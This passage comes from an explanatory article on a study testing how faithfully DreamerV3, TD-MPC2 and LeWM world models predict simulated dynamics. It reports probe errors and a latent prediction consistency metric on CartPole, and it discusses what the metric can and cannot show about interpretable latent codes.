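The sums run over episodes, and $\bar z_H$ is the average code. A perfect model scores 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0%.

The researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained separate versions of each model on images and on the simulator's true state, and evaluated them on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

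Nonlinear probes' errors were mostly 0–7% of the shuffled-target control's error for positions and 3–22% for velocities. Models trained on images did clearly worse on velocities, which they have to work out from several frames. The table gives results for CartPole.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
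| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% |

All three image models had a velocity error of about 10%, but their predictions differed enormously. Reward was also a poor guide to how well a model predicted. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks despite a very low LRC, perhaps because they also train a policy that can make up for poor predictions. LeWM has no policy and depends on its predictor for planning. With images, it predicted ten steps of CartPole well but earned little reward, because swinging up the pole takes far more than ten steps.

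Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solved its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That is too strong for one case, LeWM trained on the true state of CartPole, which still had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and earned a high reward. The conclusion fits the models trained on images much better, and researchers need an interpretable code most for those models.

Missing velocities were part of the cause. When the team supplied the true velocities along with the images, TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWM's from 96.7% to 99.6%, but DreamerV3's fell. The complexity of the observations also contributed. The team passed CartPole's true state through layers that scrambled it without losing information, and LeWM could still solve the task after one such layer but not after two or three.

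A researcher who reads the cart's position from a latent code therefore learns little about where the model predicts the cart will be half a second later. The same would be true of a sparse code, however clearly its units were labelled.

The study was not designed to compare sparse and dense codes. Its three models differ in architecture and training objective, and they do not include LpWM. LeWM, which has the densest code by design, had the highest LRC on CartPole, but the experiment does not show that density was the reason. DreamerV3's categorical state is sparse, but the team measured it as probabilities, averaged over 500 simulated futures and joined to the dense recurrent state.

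LRC also can't show whether a model's units are readable. It depends only on distances between codes, so rotating the code and the predictor together leaves it unchanged. A model that mixed the cart's position and the pole's angle in every unit could score 100%.
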